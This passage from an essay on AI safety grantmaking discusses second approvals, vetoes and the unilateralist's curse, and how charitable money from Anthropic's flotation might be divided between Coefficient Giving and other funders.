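|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approval for everything | 819 | 36 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Two approvals for everything | 441 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Two approvals for flagged proposals only | 743 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Sorting does better than either uniform rule, and only 260 of the 1,000 proposals need both approvals. But at L = 20, requiring two approvals for everything would be better if the check flagged fewer than about 53 of the harmful proposals. The example assumes that the check's mistakes are independent of the funders' mistakes. They won't be if the person who wants to make the grant also decides how risky it is, since somebody who overrates a project will probably underrate its dangers.

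The check should therefore rely on questions of fact, and somebody other than the project's champion should answer them. Three would cover most of the harms that AI safety funders worry about:

1. Will the project produce information or tools that could help someone build a weapon, attack computer systems or train more powerful AI?
2. Will the grantee approach officials, politicians or the general public?
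3. Will the project run an experiment or release something that nobody can later withdraw?

If every answer is no, the worst likely result is wasted money or a mistake that the funder can correct by ending the grant, so one approval should be enough. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker paid $7,200 for Rob Long to spend five weeks researching whether AI systems could be conscious, according to Manifund. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. If the research had led nowhere, the loss would have been $7,200 and some of Long's time, so a second reviewer would have delayed the grant while adding very little safety.

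Funders will misuse the one-approval route if they assume that a small grant carries a small risk. A few thousand dollars can pay for a campaign that antagonises a committee of legislators. Applicants can also split a risky project into parts that each look harmless, so the person checking a grant should ask what the grantee plans to do next.

### When to ask for a second yes

A proposal needs a second approval if it could do lasting harm to people who had no say in the decision. Contact with policymakers is a common example. Asya Bergal, who led the LTFF in 2022, set a much higher bar for it than for policy research. In the comments on *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, Bergal feared that a group might promote a bad policy, make an issue partisan, convince officials that people who care about the long-term future are incompetent, or occupy a role that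 a better group would otherwise have filled. A single Manifund regrantor also gave $190,000 for test questions about hazardous knowledge. That grant would need a second approval too, because nobody can withdraw the questions once they are public.

The second approver should know the subject, have a different employer and main donor from the first, and record a decision before reading the first approver's reasons. They don't have to contribute money. Their decision needs a deadline because some opportunities disappear quickly. For example, the FTX Future Fund once approved a regrant within 24 hours so that a law student with a pending offer from a law firm could take up biosecurity policy instead. If an approver misses the deadline, a substitute should decide, because paying automatically would remove the check and waiting indefinitely would amount to a veto.

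Consulting more experts can also turn a second approval into several vetoes. *Some concerns about policy work funding* raises the concern that a fund manager unsure about a policy project might ask several experts and drop it if any of them objected. If the experts object to different things, applicants face a higher bar than any one expert would set. A fund manager replied that the LTFF rarely asked more than one or two experts, but that for policy and biological risks it would probably not fund a project if the expert was negative. Bergal added that people in policy disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, so the choice of adviser made a big difference. Funders can reduce the role of luck by choosing reviewers for each subject before any applications arrive.

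### Keeping a short list for vetoes

A veto is reasonable for a few dangers so severe that one well-founded objection should outweigh any amount of support for the grant. The funder should list these dangers before seeing the applications and describe them specifically enough for an outsider to check whether a grant poses one.

The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* names two dangers that its managers particularly want to avoid: work that makes AI progress significantly faster, and "safety-washing", which makes dangerous AI look safe and so encourages complacency. Faster progress could go on a veto list if the funder narrowed it to something like publishing a method that makes the most powerful models much cheaper to train. Instructions for making a biological weapon would be another obvious entry. A second approval is better suited to safety-washing, because whether a project counts depends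 on how people will interpret it, and informed people will disagree about that.

One person or a small panel should hold the veto, because the 42% figure shows what happens when every participant has one. The holder should have to say which entry on the list applies and why, and the veto should lapse unless a second person confirms it within a few weeks. These conditions make it harder to use a veto for other purposes. In Northern Ireland, vetoes were meant to protect each community's vital interests, but politicians used them for years to try to stop same-sex marriage.

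Funders are most likely to misuse a veto to protect their reputation or hold back a rival. For example, a cautious donor might block a grant like Becker's to Long to avoid having to defend research on AI consciousness. That donor can reasonably decline to fund such work, but its embarrassment is no reason to stop another donor from funding it. Likewise, nobody who works for or funds a competitor of the applicant should hold the veto on that grant.

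Secrecy makes misuse of a veto hard to detect. *Some concerns about policy work funding* says that applicants to the LTFF reported being told that the fund had wanted to support them but an anonymous person had vetoed the grant, and that the fund couldn't say who or why. Bergal confirmed that the fund had sometimes turned projects down because of private information, and that it kept the details from applicants to protect its sources. Privacy is a better reason to withhold a name than to withhold the kind of harm feared. An applicant who knows that the worry is about contact with legislators, for example, can answer it or change the plan.

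Some vetoes are never recorded. Smaller funders may drop a project because they know the largest funder disapproves, as some people have complained, and the largest funder may not know its opinion had this effect. EA Funds became more independent of Open Philanthropy in 2023, partly to make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. A large funder can also help by publishing a list of the few kinds of work it considers harmful.

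A veto also binds only the people who accept it. *Some concerns about policy work funding* mentions five seemingly competent policy groups that the LTFF had turned down, one of which later got money from FTX. A funder that refuses a project as dangerous should therefore expect the applicant to try elsewhere. It can explain the danger to the applicant, offer to put them in touch with someone who knows how to reduce it, and ask permission to share the concern with other funders.

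The Future Fund kept its list of regrantors private, which made it harder for applicants to try one regrantor after another. One commenter argued that with a public list, applicants could exploit the system and a single regrantor would be more likely to fund something harmful. But a private list also prevents people without the right contacts from finding a regrantor.

### What funders' own rules allow

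Few AI safety funders publish rules about who can stop a grant, and two of the best-documented programmes have closed. The rules that exist differ mainly in whether anyone besides the grant's champion must approve it.

| Programme | Who can approve a grant | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF in 2023 (closed) | Fund managers, if their average score is high enough | A manager who gives a very low score, or the host charity |
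| ARM Fund | Fund managers, by the same method | As at the LTFF, with other reviewers checking legal matters |
| Future Fund regranting in 2022 (closed) | One regrantor | The fund's staff |
| Manifund regranting | One regrantor | Manifund's staff, but not the donors |
| Direct grants on Lightcone Commons | One grantor | The donor, the platform's staff or nobody, as the donor chooses |

In 2019, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund combined independent votes with discussion until they reached a consensus. By 2023, as the fund explained to donors, one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add scores. The fund made the grant if the average score passed a threshold, then 2.9.

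With only a few scorers, averaging gives a determined opponent something close to a veto. If four managers score a project and one gives it −5, the average can't exceed 2.5, even if the other three give +5. If supporters give +4 each, it takes eight of them to bring the average up to 3 against a single −5. In practice, the managers' habits limited this effect. One manager said the fund liked to make a grant if at least one manager was excited about it, and that a manager needed a strong reason to veto a project that a colleague was championing.

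The threshold also depended on the fund's finances, rising from 2.0 before November 2022 to 2.5 and then 2.9 as donations fell behind the number of good applications. This is a sensible way to ration money, but a fund's finances don't affect how dangerous a project is. The LTFF dealt with this by separately promising never to fund work it expected to do more harm than good, however much it raised. The ARM Fund still averages scores, with a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. It then sends approved grants to reviewers who check matters such as charity law and pass almost all of the grants. This legal check is useful, but it isn't a second opinion on whether a project would do harm.

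The Future Fund came closest to combining one enthusiast's approval with a separate check for harm. At its launch it promised to screen regrantors' recommendations mainly for downside risk, conflicts of interest and fit with its charitable purposes. By June 2022 regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, and staff usually cleared them within 72 hours. Staff found few grants that looked harmful, but thought they might also have stopped some worthwhile ones when they were unsure of the risks. They would probably have made about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantors. A quick central check is therefore workable, but it is unclear whether this one stopped the right projects, because the staff who did the screening also judged the results, only a few months after the programme began.

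Manifund reviews every grant before paying and reserves the right to veto one for any reason, instead of limiting vetoes to a short written list. It expects to defer to its regrantors in most cases, but applies a stricter standard when they support projects they are involved with, and generally doesn't let them pay their own salaries. Manifund could keep its discretion over vetoes and still publish the reason for each one, since it already publishes the reasons for each grant.

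*Lightcone Commons* lets donors choose how much review a direct grant gets. They can review each grant themselves, ask the platform's staff to run through a simple checklist, or have the money sent as soon as possible. The checklist would be a good place for the three factual questions, with any yes sending the grant to an outside expert. A donor's own review is a poor substitute if the donor knows little about the subject. Many applicants for small early grants will now turn to the Transformative AI Fund, which promised fast decisions and quarterly reports in its launch announcement but did not set out a voting or veto rule there.

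### The case against blocking anything

Some funders think blocking does more harm than good. Manifund doesn't give donors a veto over the regrantors they support. Its *Ways to give* argues that the extra coordination would take up everyone's time without making the grants much better. Lightcone Commons doesn't let participants block one another's grants because its founder wants people with opposed worldviews to be able to work together and split costs where they agree.

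Refusing a project can also be dangerous. *Some concerns about policy work funding* argues that funders rarely count this risk. An opening for new policy, such as the one COVID-19 created, may close while reviewers hesitate. If funders also demand stronger justification for action than for research, a field may gradually fill with people who study problems but never try to solve them.

A commenter on the same post thought that funders exaggerate the danger of policy work. The commenter argued that a policy needs support from officials, lobbyists, journalists and legislators before it takes effect, and that most bad proposals fail on the way. The commenter also noted that Carrick Flynn's 2022 run for Congress, supported by two of the largest Democratic donors, had not so far made concern for the long-term future a party issue, as many people would have expected. Bergal agreed that new groups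 are unlikely to get a harmful policy adopted or make an issue partisan, but said that officials form an impression of a group even when its proposal fails. She also said that none of the rejected projects she remembered had seemed to offer a large benefit, so the fund had given up less than its critics supposed.

These objections are strong reasons not to allow vetoes based on general unease. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* similarly argues that opponents of a project should have to name a specific harm. The objections are weaker for hazards that no later check would catch. A legislature can reject a bad bill, but nobody can stop a recipe for a weapon once it has been published.

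Funders can also make some projects safer instead of blocking them or funding them as proposed. For example, a funder could pay for a policy group to hire an experienced communications adviser before it meets any legislators. It could also pay researchers to write questions about hazardous knowledge on condition that a weapons expert reads them before anyone else does. If the reviewer objects to one part of the plan, the funder should try to change that part before refusing the grant.

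## Dividing new money between the largest funder and others

Funders may soon need to apply second approvals and vetoes to far more money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public on 19 November 2026. The company, its founders and many of its staff had promised large blocks of shares to charity. Donors can't transfer most of these shares before spring 2027, so they have a few months to decide whether to add to the money Coefficient Giving distributes or have someone else choose the grants.

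### What the flotation could release

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, set out the terms of the promises. At the offer price they come to about $248 billion:

| Source | Worth at $83 a share | How firm it is | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven founders, who pledged 80% of their equity | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable | Some after about six months, the rest within a year |
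| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company | $70 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20 billion | An outside estimate | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for employees | $46 billion | An outside estimate | After the employees give |

The employee figures are scaled down from an estimate the news site TechCrunch made at $95 a share. About half the staff take part, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee gives, or one for each share from a newer employee. All these sums depend on the share price, which moved by more than $30 in the first three days of trading. Each $10 change in the price changes the value of the public benefit fund by about $8.5 billion.

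The OpenAI Foundation's money is on a different timetable. In March 2026 the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). An equal split of $1 billion among these four areas would give AI resilience $250 million, the same as Manifund's guess for 2026, but the foundation hasn't promised an equal split.

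Even a small part of the Anthropic money would greatly increase funding for AI safety. If donors spent 5% of it each year and a fifth of that went to AI safety, the field would get about $2.5 billion a year, more than the $1.85 billion Manifund expects all funders together to give in 2026.

There are good reasons to expect less money, or at least to expect it later. Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction, let them choose charities later and have no annual payout requirement. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe." But he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors did.

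### Who will choose, and how much AI safety will get

Anthropic has not said publicly who will run its public benefit fund. In October it promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months, but it had not done so by late November. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it has to disclose less than a charitable foundation would. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, warned that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess.

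Anthropic's own board will control the fund unless Anthropic gives it separate managers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders elect the other three, because they jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, so most of the board doesn't owe its seats to the founders.

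That majority may protect the fund's independence less than it appears to. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, the people who decide where $112 billion of personal pledges go will also have a large say over the fund's $70 billion.

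The board can add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value. TechCrunch reported that the rise is measured from the offer price, so the first increase would become possible at about $124.50 a share. The increases aren't automatic, and other shareholders bear the cost, as Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Donors planning a new institution shouldn't count on them.

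Anthropic has not set aside any of the fund for AI safety. It explained in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that safety research has commercial value as well as public benefit, so it will keep that work inside the company. It listed large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses of the fund, with workers who lose out to AI as its main example. It also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so some of the AI policy work that is hardest to fund can't get money from it.

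In other recent gifts, the company has committed $200 million to research on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, $50 million to charities around San Francisco and $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the $40 million, or 9% of the total, is clearly aimed at making AI safer, and it is political spending.

A company's gifts are a poor guide to how its staff will give their own money, though. Many people joined Anthropic because they worry about advanced AI. But charities for the global poor and for animals are preparing for the same donors, and Pollard found the donors' priorities still uncertain. An AI safety group that hires in expectation of this money is taking a real risk.

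### Lewars's case for a second Coefficient Giving

In July 2026, before Anthropic had announced the fund, Jack Lewars argued that two Coefficient Givings would be better than one twice as big. He told readers to discount his argument because he advises donors and manages a global health fund, which gives away about $3 million a year and which he would like to grow to $50 million or more.

Lewars thinks the real test of concentration is whether grantees could replace their main funder, and many of Coefficient's could not. He also thinks no single funder can be good at every kind of grant. A $100,000 grant to start a project and a $100 million grant to expand an institution need different deadlines, checks and tolerance for failure.

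Lewars also doubts that any large organisation can more than double its grants in a year. Coefficient directed about $1 billion in 2025, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that handles much of Coefficient's global health giving, directed another $418 million. If he is right, the two together could handle about $2.8 billion in the next year, and anything beyond that would have to wait. He points out that the Gates Foundation took about 25 years to reach its present rate of spending.

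Coefficient can probably increase its giving faster than Lewars suggests if it makes bigger grants. By Manifund's figures, its AI safety giving will more than double in 2026. Some of that money is for multi-year grants, and a few very large grants take less staff time than hundreds of small ones. However, bigger grants favour organisations that already exist.

Lewars gives the example of Warren Buffett, who in 2006 promised most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building his own. People praised him for avoiding needless overhead. Lewars thinks a second foundation of similar size would have judged projects differently and protected the field if the first got into trouble. Buffett has since left the Gates Foundation out of his estate plans. This shows that a donor can regret merging with a larger funder, though Buffett's reasons may have had little to do with diversity of judgment.

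Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, doesn't oppose the general idea. He said in July that Coefficient might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role", because there was so much room for other organisations. The disagreement is mostly about how hard donors should work to create those organisations.

### Do fifteen funders escape the curse?

Lewars accepts as a serious objection that having more funders makes it more likely that somebody will back a harmful project. He replies that there would still be few large funders, probably fewer than fifteen, even if each Anthropic founder set up a foundation and funds like Longview and AISTOF grew considerably. He argues that a handful of funders who share information are hardly acting alone, whereas a single dominant funder has no equal to talk it out of a mistake.

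In the model, if fifteen funders separately assessed a project with a true value of −1, at least one would fund it 93% of the time, compared with 58% for five funders. For a project at −2, the chance with fifteen funders is 29%. The safety in Lewars's proposal therefore comes almost entirely from funders comparing their assessments. If the fifteen averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would fund the −1 project less than once in 10,000 times if their errors were independent, and about 9% of the time if half the variance was shared. Both rates are lower than the 16% for a single funder.

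But funders who compare notes can still ignore them. In the original paper on the curse, Bostrom and colleagues consider putting one decision-maker in charge when they let the tallest person decide, so Lewars isn't quite right that none of their remedies does this. They don't suggest that talking is enough when the most optimistic member can still fund a project alone. New large funders would need to agree on which grants require a second approval, while they are still writing their rules and have no favourite project at stake.

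The count of fifteen also leaves out small donors. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so roughly 2,650 take part in its giving programme, and many will be able to fund a $50,000 project alone. If 100 of them independently judged a project worth −2, at least one would fund it 90% of the time. Most employees will never read such a proposal, and many will give to well-known charities. Still, anyone who builds a website showing every AI safety proposal to every Anthropic employee should first build in a check for dangerous projects.

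### What could go wrong with a new large funder

A second large funder may be run by people from Coefficient. In March 2026, a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient's AI governance team to join Astralis estimated, without much confidence, that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigated AI safety grants full-time. If a new foundation hires ten experienced people from this group, existing funders lose up to a third of their full-time grant investigators, and the new hires may bring the same beliefs the foundation was meant to counterbalance.

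Under the formula for shared errors, two equal funders who share a quarter of their error variance average out mistakes as well as 1.6 independent funders. If they share nine-tenths of it, they do only as well as 1.05 independent funders. Donors who create a second Coefficient with staff from the first would still gain protection against one fortune or one reputation collapsing, but almost none against a mistaken belief about AI.

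Lewars answers that many capable people work outside this circle, including some of the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. Few of them know much about AI, so this reply is stronger for global health than for AI safety. A new AI safety funder could instead look for people who have inspected weapons programmes, run security tests or reviewed dangerous biology research. They would need time to learn the field. A lead reviewer from an existing funder could help, as long as the newcomers record their own judgments first.

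New funders will also make weaker grants at first, as Lewars concedes, but they can still be worth funding. Suppose a new funder's ordinary grants do 20% less good per dollar than Coefficient's. If a tenth of its money goes to good work that Coefficient has wrongly refused, and that work does three times as much good per dollar as Coefficient's grants, the new funder's average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.02 times Coefficient's. It does slightly more good per dollar overall, even though most of its grants are worse. If it copies Coefficient's choices and finds no such work, its average is 0.8 times Coefficient's, and the donor would have done more good by giving the money to Coefficient.

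Double funding is a smaller problem. Two funders might each give $2 million to a group that asked for $2 million in total, because neither knew about the other. The group can use the extra money over a longer period, but other projects have to wait. A shared list of pending grants would prevent most double funding. Funders can share the amounts and dates without sharing their opinions, so the list need not make their judgments more alike.

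A reckless new funder is the hardest case. Suppose five funders have typical errors of 1, and a sixth joins whose errors are twice as large. The chance that at least one of them funds a project with a value of −1 rises from 58% to 71%. A sixth funder as careful as the others would have raised it to only 65%, so the reckless one adds about twice as much risk. If it also has hundreds of millions of dollars, it can fund projects that no single small funder could afford. Experienced funders have little influence over such a donor except through advice, so they should offer it before the first grants, when a new donor is likely to want it.

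### Many donors, one company's shares

Anthropic's founders and employees could create dozens of funders with separate staff and boards, but if all the money comes from Anthropic shares, the field may still depend on the value of one company.

If the seven founders' foundations and the public benefit fund each gave an equal share of the $2.5 billion a year from the earlier example, and everyone else gave what Manifund expects for 2026, the effective number of funders would rise from 3.0 to 9.9. It would instead fall to 2.6 if the new funders were counted as one source of wealth, because Anthropic shares would supply 57% of the field's money. If the share price then halved and the new funders cut their grants in proportion, the field would lose $1.25 billion a year, more than Coefficient's expected AI safety giving in 2026.

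One advantage of this dependence is that Anthropic's shares will probably do well if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work is most urgent. But they may do badly after a serious accident or a strict new law, when safety groups might be just as busy. Donors can avoid most of this risk by selling their shares as soon as they are allowed to and holding the proceeds in other assets. They can also fund several years of a group's work at once, so that a later fall in the share price doesn't force it to lay off staff.

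Selling the shares doesn't change what the donors believe. People who have worked at Anthropic have mostly accepted that a company worried about dangerous AI should build the most advanced systems itself. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as a plan that depends on AI helping to build its successors, and as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does. Someone who helped make that plan may sincerely judge that a campaign for a unilateral pause would do harm. If a hundred colleagues reach the same judgment, it should count as much closer to one independent opinion than to a hundred.

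The problem is worse for grantees who study Anthropic. Suppose a group that tests whether the company's models are as safe as it claims gets half its budget from the founders' foundations. A damaging report could lower the share price and therefore the value of the foundations' assets. The group's director would know that next year's salaries depend partly on those foundations, and outsiders would have reason to doubt a favourable report. This would be true even if the donors never complained and had already given their shares away, so that they no longer gained personally when the price rose.

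Groups usually protect themselves by taking only a minority of their budget from any one source. This fails if a group gets 25% from each of three foundations whose founders all made their money at Anthropic, because one company's shares then supply three-quarters of its budget. Such a group should count donors whose wealth has the same origin as a single source. It could also ask donors to sell their shares and pay several years in advance, with no right to take the money back, or to let an outside panel choose the grants.

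Money from the OpenAI Foundation could help pay for scrutiny of Anthropic, and Anthropic money for scrutiny of OpenAI, since each has less to lose from criticism of its rival. Neither has much reason to support work that might cost all AI companies a lot, such as strict liability for damage. Coefficient isn't entirely separate from Anthropic either. Moskovitz and Tuna invested in the company early and, according to Pollard, moved the stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Donors whose wealth has nothing to do with AI are therefore more valuable to watchdogs than the size of their donations suggests.

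### Why outside money may go two to five times as far

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains why Coefficient estimates that outside donors can fund work two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' weakest AI safety grants.

Some of this gap comes from work that Good Ventures chooses not to fund, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Some exists because the same dollar can achieve more when it comes from a different donor. For example, a group trying to influence European officials benefits from having visibly European donors. Coefficient also thinks it has blind spots. It says it was slow to see that AI progress was making technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that AISTOF had already independently funded some of that research. Coefficient considers the whole field underfunded. Philanthropists gave about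 20 times as much to limit climate change in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024.

Matching explains another part. Many of Coefficient's best grantees want only a minority of their money from Good Ventures, so a dollar from somebody else can release about a dollar more from Good Ventures. Let w be the value of a dollar to such a grantee, measured against a dollar in Good Ventures' weakest grants. The outside dollar produces w. It also moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth w. The total gain is

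w + (w − 1) = 2w − 1.

With full matching, the gain is 2 if a grantee is 1.5 times as good as the weakest grants (w = 1.5) and 5 if it is three times as good (w = 3). These modest differences in quality are enough to produce Coefficient's whole range. The benefit shrinks as new donors arrive, because a grantee with many other supporters can accept a dollar from Good Ventures without first raising another one elsewhere.

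Coefficient made the estimate in October 2025, before its spending more than doubled and before the flotation. Its weakest grants may be worse now, which would raise the ratio, or it may have filled many of the gaps, which would lower it. Coefficient has an interest in attracting donors, but if it only wanted to increase its main donor's influence, it would be unlikely to publicise that other people's money does more good.

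The estimate supports having more donors, but a donor who funds whatever Coefficient recommends can't correct a mistake by Coefficient's staff. To do that, the donor also needs advice from someone else.

### Where an extra $100 million would do the most good

A donor with $100 million to spend on AI safety and no staff could give the money to Coefficient, start a new funder meant to become Coefficient's peer, enlarge mid-sized funds or hand it to regrantors. The sum is about 5% of the money Manifund expects in 2026, and at the field's present workload it would keep two or three full-time grantmakers busy.

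| Use of the $100 million | Independence gained | Risk of harmful grants | Quality of grants | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | None in judgment; effective number falls from 3.0 to 2.8 | Adds no new decision-maker | Highest at first, especially for large grants | Fast for groups it knows, slow for others |
| A new peer | Potentially most; effective number rises to 3.3 | One more funder who can act alone | Uncertain for a year or two | Slowest, since it must hire first |
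| Mid-sized funds | Good if their judges differ; effective number rises to 3.3 | Rises if they lower their standards | Good, with some record to check | Weeks to months |
| Regrantors | Many separate judges; effective number rises to 3.4 | Highest without a second approval | Good for small grants, falls as budgets grow | Fastest |

The effective number is little help in choosing among the last three options, because any $100 million that doesn't go through Coefficient has about the same effect on it. The donor should consider who would make the decisions and whether the recipients can use the money well.

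Coefficient has specialists who can investigate a $50 million laboratory, and few other funders do. But its staff are already short of time, so new money without new staff could just make applicants wait longer. A donor who wants its expertise can ask for a list of grants that its staff admire but Good Ventures won't make, and then fund them directly. The donor can still refuse any grant, and grantees gain a supporter who can keep funding them if Good Ventures stops.

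**A peer** needs more than $100 million. Over four years, $100 million comes to $25 million a year, about a fortieth of what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026. A funder of that size couldn't take over a grant like Resolution's. Lewars considers a new organisation a close call for someone giving a nine-figure sum, and he recommends sharing the cost with donors of similar size. He names only Anthropic's founders, the OpenAI Foundation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as potential equals to Good Ventures. The trust doesn't belong on that list because its special shares carry no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The public benefit fund, which did not exist when he wrote, would fit better if it took an interest in AI safety.

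**Mid-sized funds** already exist and can grow. An equal split among the SFF, Lightcone Commons, AISTOF and Astralis would give each $25 million. Astralis would grow by a quarter and AISTOF by about 63%, both within the doubling that Lewars thinks an organisation can manage. The donor should first check how much the funds' evaluators overlap, and should ask AISTOF who besides JueYan Zhang would review its grants.

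The main danger is that a fund with more money than good proposals will lower its bar. In the earlier twelve-judge example, if the bar fell from +1 to +0.5, the chance that at least one judge backs a project worth −1 would rise from 24% to 56%. A fund can avoid this by promising to return or hold money it can't spend well, and by reviewing proposals for harm independently of how much money it has to spend.

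**Regrantors** could use far less than $100 million. If each received $200,000, the donor would need 500 of them, and Manifund had thirteen in 2025. The first few dozen would probably be well chosen and find projects that no foundation knows about. After that, the donor would have to trust people whose judgment is largely unknown, or give good regrantors more than they can spend carefully.

For this donor, the mid-sized funds look best for perhaps half to two-thirds of the money, with $5 million to $10 million for regrantors whose riskier grants need a second approval. The rest could pay for large projects that Coefficient recommends but Good Ventures can't support. A donor with $100 million to give every year should consider founding a new funder much more seriously, particularly if two or three other donors would join and the first people hired came from outside the existing funders.

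Timing slightly changes how best to divide the money. A donor who has cash this winter can keep a promising team together for six months, or pay for a pilot that a larger donor can then expand. Most of Anthropic's employees can't do this until spring. Regrantors and quick mid-sized funds are best suited to these early grants, since a new foundation would still be looking for staff when the restrictions on selling end.

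### Signs that the balance is wrong

A donor can't tell from the number of funders whether a funding structure is working. Some of the evidence of whether it is can easily be collected once a year, and different problems need different fixes.

When a field leans too heavily on one funder or one way of thinking, the signs include these:

- Most grantees say they couldn't replace their main funder before their cash ran out, and the share who say so isn't falling.
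- Nearly all the smaller funders' grants go to organisations that the largest already supports. Anyone can check this in Manifund's Trace database.
- Years pass without the largest funder adopting a kind of work that a smaller one had backed first, as Coefficient did with technical research that AISTOF had funded.
- Groups that evaluate Anthropic or OpenAI can't find enough money from people without a stake in those companies.
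- New funders hire their senior staff mainly from Coefficient.

The signs of too many funders acting alone look different:

- Projects that two or more funders had separately judged dangerous get money anyway.
- Funded applicants often turn out to have gone through a long series of refusals, and the last funder didn't know why the others had declined.
- Second approvers almost never say no, or the person who wants to make the grant picks them.
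- Funders learn about one another's large grants from public announcements.

These symptoms may have innocent causes. Smaller funders may support the same groups as Coefficient because those groups are good, and second approvers may rarely object because applicants have learned to remove the dangerous parts of their plans. A funder can investigate by asking an outsider to judge twenty recent grants without seeing who paid for them. But if a project that several funders refused as hazardous gets money even once, the funders should immediately find out how it happened, because they may not be able to undo the damage from a second case.

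A field can show both sets of signs in the same year, in which case its large laboratories may need another large funder while its small, risky projects need a second approver.
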